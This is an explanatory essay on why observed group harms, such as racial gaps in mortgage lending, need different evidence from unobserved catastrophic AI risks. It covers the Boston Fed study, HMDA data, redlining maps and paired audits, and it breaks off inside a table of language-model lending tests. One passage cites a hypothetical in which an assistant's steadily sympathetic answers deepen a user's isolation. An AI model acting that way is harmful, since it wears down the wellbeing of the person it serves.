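# Why observed group harms and unobserved catastrophic risks need different kinds of evidence

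## Two kinds of claim about harm from AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a place on a hospital list. Researchers worry that these systems treat some groups worse than others, and they can check this in records of what happened to people. Harm that shows up in these records is observed group harm. Other researchers, and some of the people who built the technology, worry that more capable AI could cause deaths or damage on a very large scale, up to human extinction. This is catastrophic AI risk, and there are no records of such an event to study because none has occurred.

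One claim about harm from AI might be that a particular lender charged Black borrowers more than their risk justified. Another might be that AI will cause a catastrophe within thirty years. Either could be true, but checking them would require very different kinds of evidence.

The lending claim has a close counterpart in real life. In December 2011 the Justice Department announced a $335 million settlement with Countrywide Financial, which until 2008 was one of the largest mortgage lenders in the United States. *BofA in $335M settlement over Countrywide loans* (Gogoi and Pickler, 2011) reports that the complaint accused Countrywide of charging over 200,000 African-American and Hispanic borrowers higher fees and rates than white borrowers "with a similar credit profile". The loans dated from 2004 to 2008, and the Attorney General said in a Justice Department speech that they were made in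 more than 180 local markets across 41 states and the District of Columbia. Because the case settled, no trial tested the allegations, but a trial could have done so by using the loan files to match borrowers on whatever predicts default and compare the prices they paid. If Black borrowers paid the same as white borrowers who looked equally likely to repay, or if the extra they paid only covered extra losses on their loans, the claim is false.

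The best-known version of the catastrophe claim comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel prize in physics for his work on AI. He put the chance of human extinction within three decades at "10% to 20%", according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*. The claim concerns everyone alive between now and the mid-2050s and names no particular company or system. To check a plain claim that AI will cause a catastrophe in that time, people would first have to settle how many deaths make a catastrophe and how large a part AI must play in causing them. Thirty years without one would then show the claim false, but too late for anyone who has to decide something now. Survival would not show Hinton's forecast false, because he gives it a chance of at least 80 per cent, and nobody would be left to check the forecast after an extinction.

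### Counting, believing and comparing

Harm is damage that has already happened to someone, and risk is the possibility of damage. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes four uses of the word "risk": an unwanted event, the cause of that event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its cost. She illustrates the last with a medical chatbot that gives wrong advice in 1 per cent of consultations. If the average liability claim is $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. In the lending claim, "risk" means a probability, the borrower's chance of default, while people who call AI an existential risk usually mean the unwanted event itself.

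A lender gets its probability from a frequency, the share of past borrowers with a certain credit score and income who stopped paying. Hinton's figure is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly he believes that something will happen, and isn't based on a count of past cases.

Estimating a probability by counting past cases requires a reference class, the set of cases similar enough to the new one to supply a probability for it. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain the idea through car insurance in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of a crash from the records of other drivers, perhaps those in the same city, and narrows the set by age and type of car. No rule determines which set is correct. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice might change the estimate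 by 20 per cent, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice matters far more for political events. A forecaster asked in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro could have used failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions, and each would have given a different starting estimate. For extinction by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reject all of these because none helps to establish whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. They add that the problem differs from ordinary forecasting in degree, not in kind.

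The lending claim also depends on something nobody can observe. "More than their risk justified" implies a comparison with a counterfactual, the price the same borrower would have paid had she been white. Countrywide made more than 4 million home loans in the period, so what white borrowers with similar files paid can serve as an estimate, though its accuracy depends on what the files leave out. An AI catastrophe also has a counterfactual, the same decades without the AI, but there are no other worlds from which to estimate it.

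Victims can be identifiable, meaning that someone can name them, or statistical, meaning that they are a number expected or inferred in some population. People can move from one category to the other. Swanson reports in *Countrywide/BOA to Reimburse Minority Borrowers $335 Million* that the Countrywide order set up a process to identify and compensate individual borrowers. Until that process reached them, most were known only as part of a total. Extinction is an unusual case because its victims would be everyone alive, but knowing who they would be is not evidence that it will happen.

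### Redlining, treatment and impact

Some of the terms for discrimination in lending are currently in dispute. Redlining was the practice of refusing or discouraging credit because of where people lived, above all in neighbourhoods with many Black residents. The word comes from 1930s maps on which a federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, coloured in red the areas it rated most hazardous for lenders, based partly on the race of the residents. A Black family with a steady income could fail to get a mortgage because of the street it lived on. The Countrywide suit described something closer to the reverse. As Swanson reported, it alleged that the company had targeted communities of colour with expensive credit during the housing boom.

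The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars creditors from discriminating against applicants because of race, sex and other factors. Lawyers have long read such bans in two ways. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of the protected trait, as when a loan officer adds half a point to the rate because the borrower is Black. Disparate impact means disproportionately harming a protected group, even without that motive. Suppose a bank refuses every mortgage under $100,000. If homes in Black neighbourhoods sell for less, the policy excludes more Black applicants even though it treats all applicants alike. On this theory, the bank breaks the law unless it has sufficient justification.

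Since 21 July 2026, the federal regulation that implements the Act has excluded disparate impact. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulation, had never taken that position in the statute's nearly fifty years. According to KPMG (2026), the bureau argues that discrimination "on the basis of" race does not refer to an action's effects. Fair-housing and civil-rights groups have challenged the rule in two federal courts. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026) reports that the rule stays in force while the cases proceed and that the parties to the Washington case will file briefs until January 2027.

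The rule changes whether an unintended and unjustified burden on one group breaches this statute, but not what any borrower paid. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) described disparate impact as "statistical analyses for identifying discriminatory lending practices", which confuses a legal theory with one kind of evidence for it. Lawyers also use statistics to prove intentional discrimination. So the lending claim can be true and well supported while it is still unsettled whether anyone broke the law.

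### Whether it has happened and how many it reaches

Public debate about AI tends to set present harm to minorities against future harm to everybody. Kasirzadeh cites a 2023 television interview in which Hinton said that his concerns were different from those of Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on bias in AI, and that hers were not "existentially serious". This division conflates whether a harm has happened with how many people it reaches, but there are real examples of every combination of the two.

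| | Confined to a group | Catastrophic in scale |
|---|---|---|
| **Observed** | Countrywide's lending from 2004 to 2008 | The COVID-19 pandemic |
| **Not observed** | Bias in a credit model that no lender has deployed yet | Catastrophic loss of control over AI |

COVID-19 killed people around the world and did far more harm than any lender could. Yet epidemiologists study it much as an investigator studies the lender Countrywide, by comparing records of what happened to different people in different places. They can also compare it with earlier pandemics, such as those of 1918, 1957 and 1968.

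A credit model that has not been deployed has not harmed anyone, but there can still be good evidence that it is biased. The lender can run thousands of old applications through the model, change only a name or postcode, and run them again to see whether the decisions change. Earlier credit models also provide a basis for estimating how likely bias is. Catastrophic loss of control, in which AI systems do enormous damage and people cannot regain control of them, has no past cases and cannot be reproduced in full, although developers can test for some of the abilities it would require.

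Asteroids make a cleaner comparison, because the potential victims are the same as in the worst AI case. Nobody has observed an impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how astronomers use the relation between an asteroid's energy and its frequency to estimate how often large ones strike. This evidence is far better than the evidence for an AI catastrophe, although neither event has a precedent. It comes mostly from repeated small impacts, with help from a physical theory that lets astronomers extrapolate to larger ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will handle it.

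The identity of the victims can matter to the evidence. Researchers can compare prices by race only if someone has recorded borrowers' race, and whose circumstances get recorded is partly a political matter. But identity matters here through its effect on what gets observed, not as a separate property of harms to minorities.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to help governments with an "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. The report covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of what AI can do, and leaves out bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. Some of the emerging risks, such as AI-assisted fraud and non-consensual intimate imagery, have already caused documented harm, so "emerging" in the report does not mean "unobserved".

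### When observable harms add up to a catastrophe

Kasirzadeh's own proposal does not fit in a single cell of the table. An existential risk is usually defined as a risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could not recover. She argues that most writers on the subject assume a *decisive* hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event causes the extinction or decline. The standard example is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligent AI that uses every resource on Earth, including people, to make paperclips. In her *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken a society's ability to absorb shocks, until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

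She works this out in a thought experiment set in 2040, using invented figures. Automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, fabricated video and text have made public argument almost impossible, and criminals hack networked refrigerators and mirrors to steal people's identities. Then an AI-driven cyberattack brings down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people riot because they no longer trust any source of information, and governments with crises at home fail to coordinate while regional conflicts grow into wars. Discriminatory profiling is also part of the background, so a harm of the Countrywide type could contribute in a small way to an existential catastrophe.

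A line of probability shows where the evidence runs out. Let *H* stand for the build-up of harms and *C* for the collapse. If this kind of collapse can come about only through the build-up, then

P(*C*) = P(*H*) × P(*C* | *H*),

where P(*C* | *H*) is the chance that collapse follows once the harms are there. Better records of identity theft, lost jobs or biased decisions can move P(*H*) towards 1. They do much less for P(*C* | *H*), which depends on whether the harms feed one another, whether there is a threshold, and whether a society that crosses it can come back. The individual harms belong in the table's top row. The step from them to collapse belongs with loss of control.

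Even P(*H*) is harder to estimate than it looks. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, but over many sessions the user may find it harder to consider another view. The company could have every exchange on file and still have no record of a harm. If the user becomes isolated, the assistant may have contributed, or she may have turned to it because she was already isolated. Averages over all users can also hide the few who do badly. Li and colleagues present this as an illustration and do not claim that it is common. They call for research that follows users over time and has suitable comparisons.

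For P(*C* | *H*), Kasirzadeh has partial precedents: a trading error that sets off a chain of automated orders, a failed power station that takes down a grid, and COVID-19. The pandemic supports her point about how tightly connected economies and supply chains are, because a local outbreak disrupted them across the world. But most of those economies then recovered, and an existential catastrophe is by definition one without recovery. She does not give a value for any threshold. She also allows for local recoveries along the way, so a society's recovery from one shock does not refute the hypothesis, and it is hard to say what would count against it before the final outcome is known.

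Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback in Kasirzadeh's scenario makes matters worse, and that nobody organises, legislates or turns against the technology to any useful effect. He makes the same objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), which describes people gradually losing influence over the economy, culture and the state. This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose scenario includes citizens resisting surveillance, though their resistance only provokes more of it. His main point seems right, because people respond to danger and their responses could lower P(*C* | *H*) a good deal. Historical records can provide some evidence about this, since historians can study how societies responded to earlier technologies, but Jedlička uses his own cases as illustrations and does not estimate how often resistance works. Kasirzadeh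 wants oversight bodies in each sector to pool data on disruptions, as financial regulators do when they track risks to the whole system. If those bodies also recorded how long each recovery took, they could begin to estimate the frequency of shocks that societies survive.

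## What gaps between groups show about lending

A lender records its decision on every application, so a natural first check for discrimination is to compare how often it approves each group. A measured difference in outcomes between groups is called a disparity statistic, and a common one is the adverse impact ratio. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the approval rate for a protected group divided by the rate for a reference group, such as men or non-Hispanic white borrowers, so a ratio of 1 means the rates are equal.

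Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. Group A has 800 low-risk and 200 high-risk applicants, and group B has 400 low-risk and 600 high-risk applicants. The lender approves 90 per cent of low-risk applicants and 40 per cent of high-risk applicants in both groups.

Group A: (0.9 × 800 + 0.4 × 200) ÷ 1,000 = 80 per cent

Group B: (0.9 × 400 + 0.4 × 600) ÷ 1,000 = 60 per cent

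The adverse impact ratio is 60 ÷ 80, or 0.75, even though the lender treats applicants of equal risk alike. The whole gap comes from differences in risk between the groups' applicants.

The ratio also depends on whether the analyst counts approvals or denials. American lenders denied 18 per cent of Black mortgage applicants and 8 per cent of white ones in 2018 and 2019, according to *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024). The gap looks severe when the analyst counts denials, because Black applicants were denied more than twice as often, but mild when the analyst counts approvals, because the ratio is then 82 ÷ 92, or 0.89.

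The example assumes that the lender's risk labels are accurate. Suppose instead that 200 of the 600 people in group B whom the lender calls high-risk would repay as reliably as its low-risk applicants. The lender approves 80 of them, but with an accurate score it would have approved 180, raising group B's overall approval rate to 70 per cent. An analyst who compares people with the same score will still find that both groups have approval rates of 90 per cent for low-risk applicants and 40 per cent for high-risk ones, and will conclude that the lender is fair. Coots and colleagues found an error of this kind at an online lender, though there it favoured Black borrowers. Adjusting for risk can therefore refute a false claim of unfairness or hide real unfairness, depending on whether the measure of risk is equally accurate for both groups.

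### What mortgage lenders have to record

Comparisons like these need records, which American mortgage lenders have to file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). Congress passed the act in 1975 after community activists complained that banks had marked off parts of cities where they would not lend (Munnell, Browne and colleagues, *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, 1992). At first lenders reported only how many loans they had made and where. From 1990 they also had to report each applicant's race, sex and income, and whether they had turned the application down.

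The first of the new data came out in October 1991 and caused an uproar. Lenders had denied Black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as white ones, and in Boston they had denied high-income minority applicants more often than low-income white ones. Lenders replied, correctly, that the records left out credit histories and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. In the journal version of the Boston study, Munnell, Tootell and colleagues (1996) wrote that such omissions made "any conclusion about race's role in mortgage lending impossible".

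Since 2018 most lenders have also had to report the applicant's credit score, debt payments as a share of income, the loan as a share of the property's value, and a reason for each denial. Small lenders are exempt from reporting these. Race is often missing too. Of the nearly 9 million applications that Bhutta and colleagues studied, 1.2 million had no race recorded, and lenders denied 15 per cent of those.

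### Comparing like with like

Regression adjustment is the standard way to compare applicants who differ in race but not in risk. The analyst first lists everything a lender might properly consider and collects it for each application. She then fits an equation that predicts the decision from those factors and from race:

chance of denial = *a* + *b* × Black + *c*₁ × credit score + *c*₂ × debt + …

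"Black" is 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a white one. A computer finds the values of *a*, *b* and the *c*s that best reproduce the real decisions. The key number is *b*, the gap that remains between Black and white applicants with the same score, debts and so on. In the example above, *b* is 20 percentage points if the equation leaves out risk and zero if it includes risk.

A factor that affects lenders' decisions, differs between the groups and is missing from the equation will distort *b*. The distortion is roughly the factor's effect on denial multiplied by the difference between the groups. Suppose having no savings raises the chance of denial by 10 percentage points, and that among people with otherwise identical files, 50 per cent of Black applicants and 30 per cent of white applicants have no savings. Then *b* is 10 × 0.2 = 2 points too high, and an analyst could report a 2-point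 racial gap in a market where no lender considered race.

Adjusting for more variables can hide discrimination. If a lender marks down certain postcodes because Black people live there, an analyst who adjusts for postcode will compare neighbours with one another and may find no gap, because the adjustment removes the effect she was looking for. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a lender that uses an applicant's high school to estimate wealth it can't observe. The school may well predict default, but it may also correlate with race among equally wealthy people, in which case using it penalises some minority applicants for reasons unrelated to their finances.

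A variable can also be biased before it enters the equation. If loan officers help white applicants document a second income but don't help Black applicants do the same, the Black applicants will appear to have more debt relative to their income. Bhutta and colleagues checked for this by comparing the income that recent borrowers reported in a survey with the income their lenders had recorded. The lender's figure was often lower, but no more often for minority borrowers than for others.

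Which variables researchers should adjust for depends on the question. A lower credit score may be the result of discrimination by an employer years earlier. Researchers should adjust for the score if they want to know whether the mortgage lender added a further disadvantage, but not if they want to know the total disadvantage.

### The Boston study

The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston tried to collect information missing from the 1990 records. It asked 131 lenders for 38 further facts about every application from a Black or Hispanic applicant and about a random sample of 3,300 from white applicants. The questions covered debts, savings, credit history, employment and the property. Munnell and colleagues excluded refinancings, withdrawals and incomplete files, which left 3,062 applications. Of these, lenders had denied 28.1 per cent of those from Black and Hispanic applicants and 10.3 per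 cent of those from white applicants.

The minority applicants had weaker files on average, with less wealth, smaller down payments and worse credit histories, and this accounted for much of the gap but not all of it. The 1992 paper estimates that minority applicants with the same characteristics as white applicants would have been denied 17 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent for the white applicants themselves. For the 1996 version, Bartlett and colleagues report that white applicants with the minority applicants' characteristics would have been denied 20 per cent of the time, against an actual minority rate of 28 per cent. The adjusted gap in Boston is therefore 6 or 8 percentage points, depending partly on whose characteristics the calculation uses.

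Race made little difference to applicants with unblemished credentials, since lenders approved 97 per cent of the minority applicants in this group. But fewer than one borrower in five had such credentials. For the rest, lenders could cite "compensating factors", such as a large down payment that made up for high debts, and they seem to have overlooked flaws more readily in white applicants' files. Munnell and colleagues also tested whether minority applicants had gone to tougher lenders, and found that this explained almost none of the gap. Their results were similar for large and small lenders.

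Critics said the study omitted variables, used the wrong equation, contained data errors and ignored racial differences in foreclosure. Browne and Tootell (1995), in *Mortgage Lending in Boston?*, replied that race still affected decisions after they accounted for points raised by some of the strongest critics. Both had co-written the original study, so their reply was not an independent check. The original defence against the charge of omitted variables was that the bank had asked about every factor lenders named, and that no reviewer had suggested another economic factor. This is reasonable, but it can't rule out a factor that nobody thought of.

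### Prices without credit risk

Bartlett and colleagues looked for loans on which the missing facts should not matter. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, buy and guarantee most ordinary American mortgages. They take on the risk of default and charge the lender a fee from a grid based on the borrower's credit score and the loan as a share of the property's value. Two borrowers in the same cell of the grid therefore cost the lender the same in credit risk, so if one pays a higher interest rate, the lender must have a reason other than credit risk.

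The 2019 paper found that, within cells, Black and Latino borrowers paid 7.9 basis points more on loans to buy a home and 3.6 more on refinancing loans. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so 7.9 basis points on a $200,000 loan is about $158 a year. Bartlett and colleagues put the total at $765 million a year. Despite the study's clever design, its estimates changed a lot in the journal version (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues 2022). That version also covers loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), yet its total is lower, at over $450 million. The 2019 paper reported price gaps about 40 per cent smaller at online lenders than at face-to-face lenders, but the 2022 version reported similar gaps at both for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans.

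The grid rules out credit risk as an explanation for the gap, but others remain. Borrowers can pay an upfront fee, known as discount points, for a lower rate, and some groups may do so more often. The 2019 paper reports that its results hold up against this concern. It suggests that lenders may charge more to people who shop around less, or in places with few competitors. The paper counts the resulting gap as discrimination because courts applying disparate impact have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification. Someone who thinks discrimination requires treating people differently because of race could accept every figure in the paper and still not call the gap discrimination.

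### Nine million applications

Bhutta and colleagues returned to the Boston study's question about approval and denial, using the expanded records for 2018 and 2019. These records also included recommendations from underwriting software, which the Boston data did not have. Lenders now run most applications through software from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the FHA, which recommends whether to accept them. The software is not allowed to use race or neighbourhood, and a human underwriter can overrule it.

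| Gap compared with white applicants, in percentage points | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender denials, no adjustment | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Lender denials, adjusted for the software's recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Lender denials, adjusted also for credit score, debts, loan size, income, county, lender and other factors | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Software's negative recommendations, adjusted for the same recorded factors | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

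Adjustment shrinks the gap for Black applicants by more than three-quarters. It slightly widens the gap for Asian applicants because their files are stronger than white applicants' files on some measures, which the unadjusted comparison doesn't take into account.

The bottom row is a check for omitted variables. Software that cannot use race should give the same result to applicants with identical files, so its 1.5-point gap for Black applicants must come from information it uses that the HMDA records lack, such as cash reserves. If underwriters use the same information, it could explain part of the 2-point gap in lenders' own decisions.

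In a second check, Bhutta and colleagues measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was with white applicants and compared this with the lender's leftover gap for minority applicants. Stricter lenders tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.63 for Black applicants, and the least strict lenders had gaps close to zero. Stricter lenders also had fewer borrowers who fell behind on their payments. Bhutta and colleagues infer that strict lenders apply tougher standards to everyone on facts missing from the records, that more minority applicants fail to meet those standards, and that the 2-point gap therefore overstates the effect of unequal treatment.

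This inference is plausible, but bias could produce the same correlation. Suppose every lender turned down Black applicants a fifth more often than equally risky white ones. The bias would add 1 percentage point to the gap at a lender that denies 5 per cent of white applicants, and 4 points at one that denies 20 per cent. The gap would be wider at stricter lenders even if the records were complete. Better repayment at strict lenders indicates that their standards work, which is consistent with either explanation.

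Lenders often attribute the extra denials of minority applicants to incomplete applications or to information they could not verify. However, in the survey of people who did get a mortgage, Black borrowers were more likely than comparable white borrowers to report a delayed closing, and far more likely to report delays that forced them to redo paperwork. If lenders give some applicants less help, they are partly responsible when those applicants' forms are incomplete.

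The journal version, by Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), keeps the estimate of 1 to 2 points. *The Role of Race in Mortgage Application Denials*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, uses the same expanded records and estimates the gap at 2.9 points for Black applicants. Lenders denied only 3.8 per cent of all applications in that sample, so a gap of 2.9 points is large by comparison.

Bhutta and colleagues attribute the fall in the gap, from about 8 percentage points in Boston to 2 nationally, mainly to better compliance with the law. Lower denial rates alone do not explain the fall, because the ratio of actual to expected denials also fell. In Boston, lenders denied 28 per cent of minority applicants where 20 per cent would have been expected, a ratio of 1.4. In 2018 and 2019, lenders denied 18 per cent of Black applicants against an expected 16 per cent, a ratio of about 1.1. However,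 one study covers a single city and the other most of the country, and underwriting software arrived in between, so the comparison cannot show how much of the fall came from compliance.

Bhutta and colleagues differ from Bartlett and colleagues more in how they define discrimination. Bartlett and colleagues mainly study the prices borrowers paid and count any difference unrelated to credit risk as discrimination, while Bhutta and colleagues look for lenders who treat identical files differently because of race. Bartlett and colleagues also report denial gaps of 7 to 10 percentage points in the 2022 version, but Bhutta and colleagues point out that those gaps don't adjust for applicants' credit scores. Bhutta and colleagues also examined prices and found unexplained gaps of only 1 basis point for Black borrowers and 2 for Hispanic borrowers.

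### Guessing race from a name and an address

Outside mortgages, American law generally forbids lenders to ask about race. Anyone who wants to compare groups of personal-loan applicants has to infer it, usually by Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The method starts from the share of people with a given surname who belong to each racial group, as counted in the census, and updates it with the racial make-up of the area where the applicant lives:

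P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white. She lives in an area that is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. The odds that she is Black are then 3 to 1, so the method gives a probability of 75 per cent. The calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live.

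An analyst can use these probabilities as weights or assign each person to the likeliest group. Coots and colleagues did both and got similar results, but neither method removes errors in the probabilities. The lender from the earlier example approves 80 per cent of group A and 60 per cent of group B. If a tenth of the people labelled A really belong to B, a quarter of those labelled B belong to A, and the mistakes are random, the lender will seem to approve 78 per cent of A and 65 per cent of B. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 13, and the adverse impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.83, even though the lender's decisions haven't changed.

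Real mistakes are unlikely to be random. A Black applicant in a mostly white suburb is more likely to be labelled white, and may also have a higher income than the Black applicants the method labels correctly. Leaving such applicants out of the Black group can make the measured gap too large. Using addresses also creates a problem for studies of redlining, because the method counts a white applicant in a Black neighbourhood as partly Black. A lender that avoids the neighbourhood will then seem to treat people differently by race, even if it treats all the residents alike.

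### People who never apply

Approval rates are weakest as evidence when lenders discourage people from applying. Suppose the lender in the first example persuades 500 of group B's 600 high-risk applicants not to apply. It then approves 360 of the 400 low-risk applicants and 40 of the 100 remaining high-risk applicants, a total of 400 out of 500, or 80 per cent. The adverse impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 1, even though the number of people in group B who get a loan falls from 600 to 400.

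Redlining could work this way, and the first attempts to measure it counted loans by neighbourhood instead of by applicant. A 1989 study by the Boston Fed found 24 per cent fewer mortgages, relative to the number of owner-occupied homes, in Black neighbourhoods than in white ones after adjusting for income, wealth and other factors. Munnell and colleagues acknowledge that banks may have refused people, or fewer people may have tried to buy. The later study avoided this ambiguity by including only people who had applied.

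Bhutta and colleagues looked for discouraged applicants by comparing formal applications with credit checks, which a lender usually runs when someone first enquires. If lenders were turning minority enquirers away early, a smaller share of their checks should lead to applications. Black borrowers were slightly more likely than white borrowers to go on to apply, and Hispanic borrowers slightly less. But the credit checks came from people who already had a mortgage, so they exclude, for example, a tenant who had never owned a home because no bank would lend on her street.

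Historians and economists have instead studied redlining through what happened to the neighbourhoods. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) drew its maps for 239 cities between 1935 and 1940. It graded areas from A, the safest, to D, and coloured C areas yellow and D areas red. According to the notes on one area in Tacoma, Washington, it might have been yellow if Black and immigrant families had not lived there.

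Red areas did badly in the decades after the maps were drawn, but they might have done badly anyway. In *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC “Redlining” Maps*, Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2021) tried to separate the maps' effect from what would have happened without them, using digitised maps of 149 cities and census records from 1910 to 2010. They compared quarter-mile-wide strips on either side of a boundary between grades, where residents had much the same access to jobs, transport and amenities. This comparison was not enough on its own because the two sides already differed in 1930, before any map existed. The D side of the average C–D boundary was 8.6 per cent Black and the C side 2.4 per cent, and the difference had been growing.

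So Aaronson and colleagues added a comparison group of other boundaries, weighted to make the differences in race and housing across them before the maps nearly match those across the real boundaries. If the differences then grew more across the real boundaries than across the comparison boundaries, they attributed the excess to the maps. As a second check, they examined real boundaries that the characteristics of the area gave little reason to draw, some of which may have served only to close off a shape on the map. The two sides of these boundaries had been alike before the maps. As a third check, they compared places just above 40,000 people with places just below, because the corporation mapped only cities of at least that size.

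All three indicated that lower grades led to less home ownership, lower house values and more segregation. Aaronson and colleagues estimate that the maps account for 15 to 30 per cent of the gaps between C and D neighbourhoods in home ownership and the share of Black residents from 1950 to 1980, and for 40 per cent of the gap in house values. Many of the effects faded after 1970, following laws against discrimination in housing and credit, though other things changed in those years too. C areas next to B areas also suffered, despite having almost no Black residents when the maps were drawn, so the harm extended beyond the group usually associated with redlining.

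The study has no records of individuals whom banks refused. Historians disagree about how many private lenders saw the maps, and the FHA drew similar ones, few of which survive. In Chicago, where the FHA map survives, areas with about 82 per cent of the population have the same grade on both maps, so the FHA may have caused part of the measured effect. The comparison of boundaries is good evidence that grading harmed neighbourhoods, but weaker evidence of which institution caused the harm.

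### Sampling error, cause and law

Even a perfectly recorded gap might be due to chance. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the 20-point gap in the first example has a margin of error of about 4 points at 95 per cent confidence. With 50 in each group, the margin is about 17 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 3 to 37 points. Small numbers are normal for a single lender. The 131 lenders in the Boston survey averaged fewer than nine applications each from Black or Hispanic people that year. Munnell and colleagues concluded that bias would usually be visible only in the pooled files of many lenders, which is a problem for a regulator who has to bring a case against one of them.

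Pooling data makes chance an unlikely explanation. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) found in *Racial and Ethnic Mortgage Rate Disparities, 2000-2023* that borrowers in mostly Black and Hispanic areas paid higher rates than similarly qualified borrowers in mostly white areas every year from 2000 to 2022, though not in 2023. Chance is unlikely to produce such a long run. The 2-point gap that Bhutta and colleagues found has a margin of error of only about 0.2 points, but that margin accounts only for chance. It would be just as narrow if missing data on savings explained the entire gap, so millions more applications would not settle the cause.

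The size of a gap also doesn't determine whether a lender broke the law. At least ten of the 100 largest lenders had adjusted gaps of 4 points or more for each minority group. One such lender might have underwriters who mark down Black applicants because of their race, which is disparate treatment and illegal. Another might require larger savings from every applicant, which raises a question of disparate impact. The regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has not covered disparate impact since July 2026. To tell the two lenders apart, an investigator would need to know what each would have decided if the same applicant had been white.

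## Tests that change only an applicant's apparent group

Nobody can observe what a lender would have decided if the same applicant had been white, but researchers can approximate that comparison by writing the applications themselves. In a counterfactual audit, or paired test, they submit two applications that are identical except for a signal of race, such as the applicant's name, and compare the decisions. A lender might treat the two applications in a single pair differently by chance, so researchers repeat the test many times and average the results.

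If the lender approves only the white-named applicant in *b* of *N* pairs, and only the Black-named applicant in *c* of them, then

gap = (*b* − *c*) ÷ *N*

Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, the lender approves only the white-named applicant in 70 and only the Black-named applicant in 40. The gap in approval rates is 3 percentage points. Pairs in which the lender approves or rejects both applicants add nothing to the gap.

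Regression adjustment compares different people, who may differ in ways the records leave out. In a paired test, the researcher writes both files and gives the two applicants the same savings and debts. The test can therefore detect disparate treatment, such as an underwriter marking down Black applicants because of their race. It cannot detect disparate impact from a rule that requires large savings of everyone, because both files list the same savings.

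### Names on résumés

In *Are Emily & Greg More Employable Than Lakisha & Jamal?*, the model for most later work, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent fictitious résumés to employers who had advertised jobs in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They randomly gave each résumé an African-American-sounding or white-sounding name. Over many résumés, random assignment keeps either set of names from ending up with the better ones, so there is no need to send an employer identical résumés, which the employer might notice. Randomised trials of whether AI helps people carry out dangerous tasks rely on the same principle.

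Résumés with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks for interviews than those with Black-sounding names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, put the gap at about 3.2 percentage points, on a base of 6.5 per cent for Black-sounding names. At those rates, someone with a Black-sounding name would need to send about 15 résumés to get one callback, compared with about 10 for someone with a white-sounding name. The gap was similar across occupations, industries and sizes of employer.

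Gao and colleagues report that Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies and found a gap of 1.6 points. Measuring a gap that small takes thousands of applications, and each one takes up a real employer's time.

### The same test on a language model

Researchers can ask a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to play the employer or the lender. They can send it applications that are identical except for the applicant's apparent group, because it keeps no memory of the first application when it receives the second. Testing a model is also very cheap. Young and Matthews (2026) paid 66 cents for 3,120 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*

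In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) applied the method to mortgages. They took 1,000 real applications from the 2022 HMDA records and made six versions of each, pairing each of two races with credit scores of 640, 715 and 790. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. In further experiments, they either removed the line stating the applicant's race and signalled race through a name or a city instead, or kept the line and told the model to "use no bias".

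| How the application signalled race | Approval gap against Black applicants | Extra interest for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 8.5 percentage points | 35 basis points |
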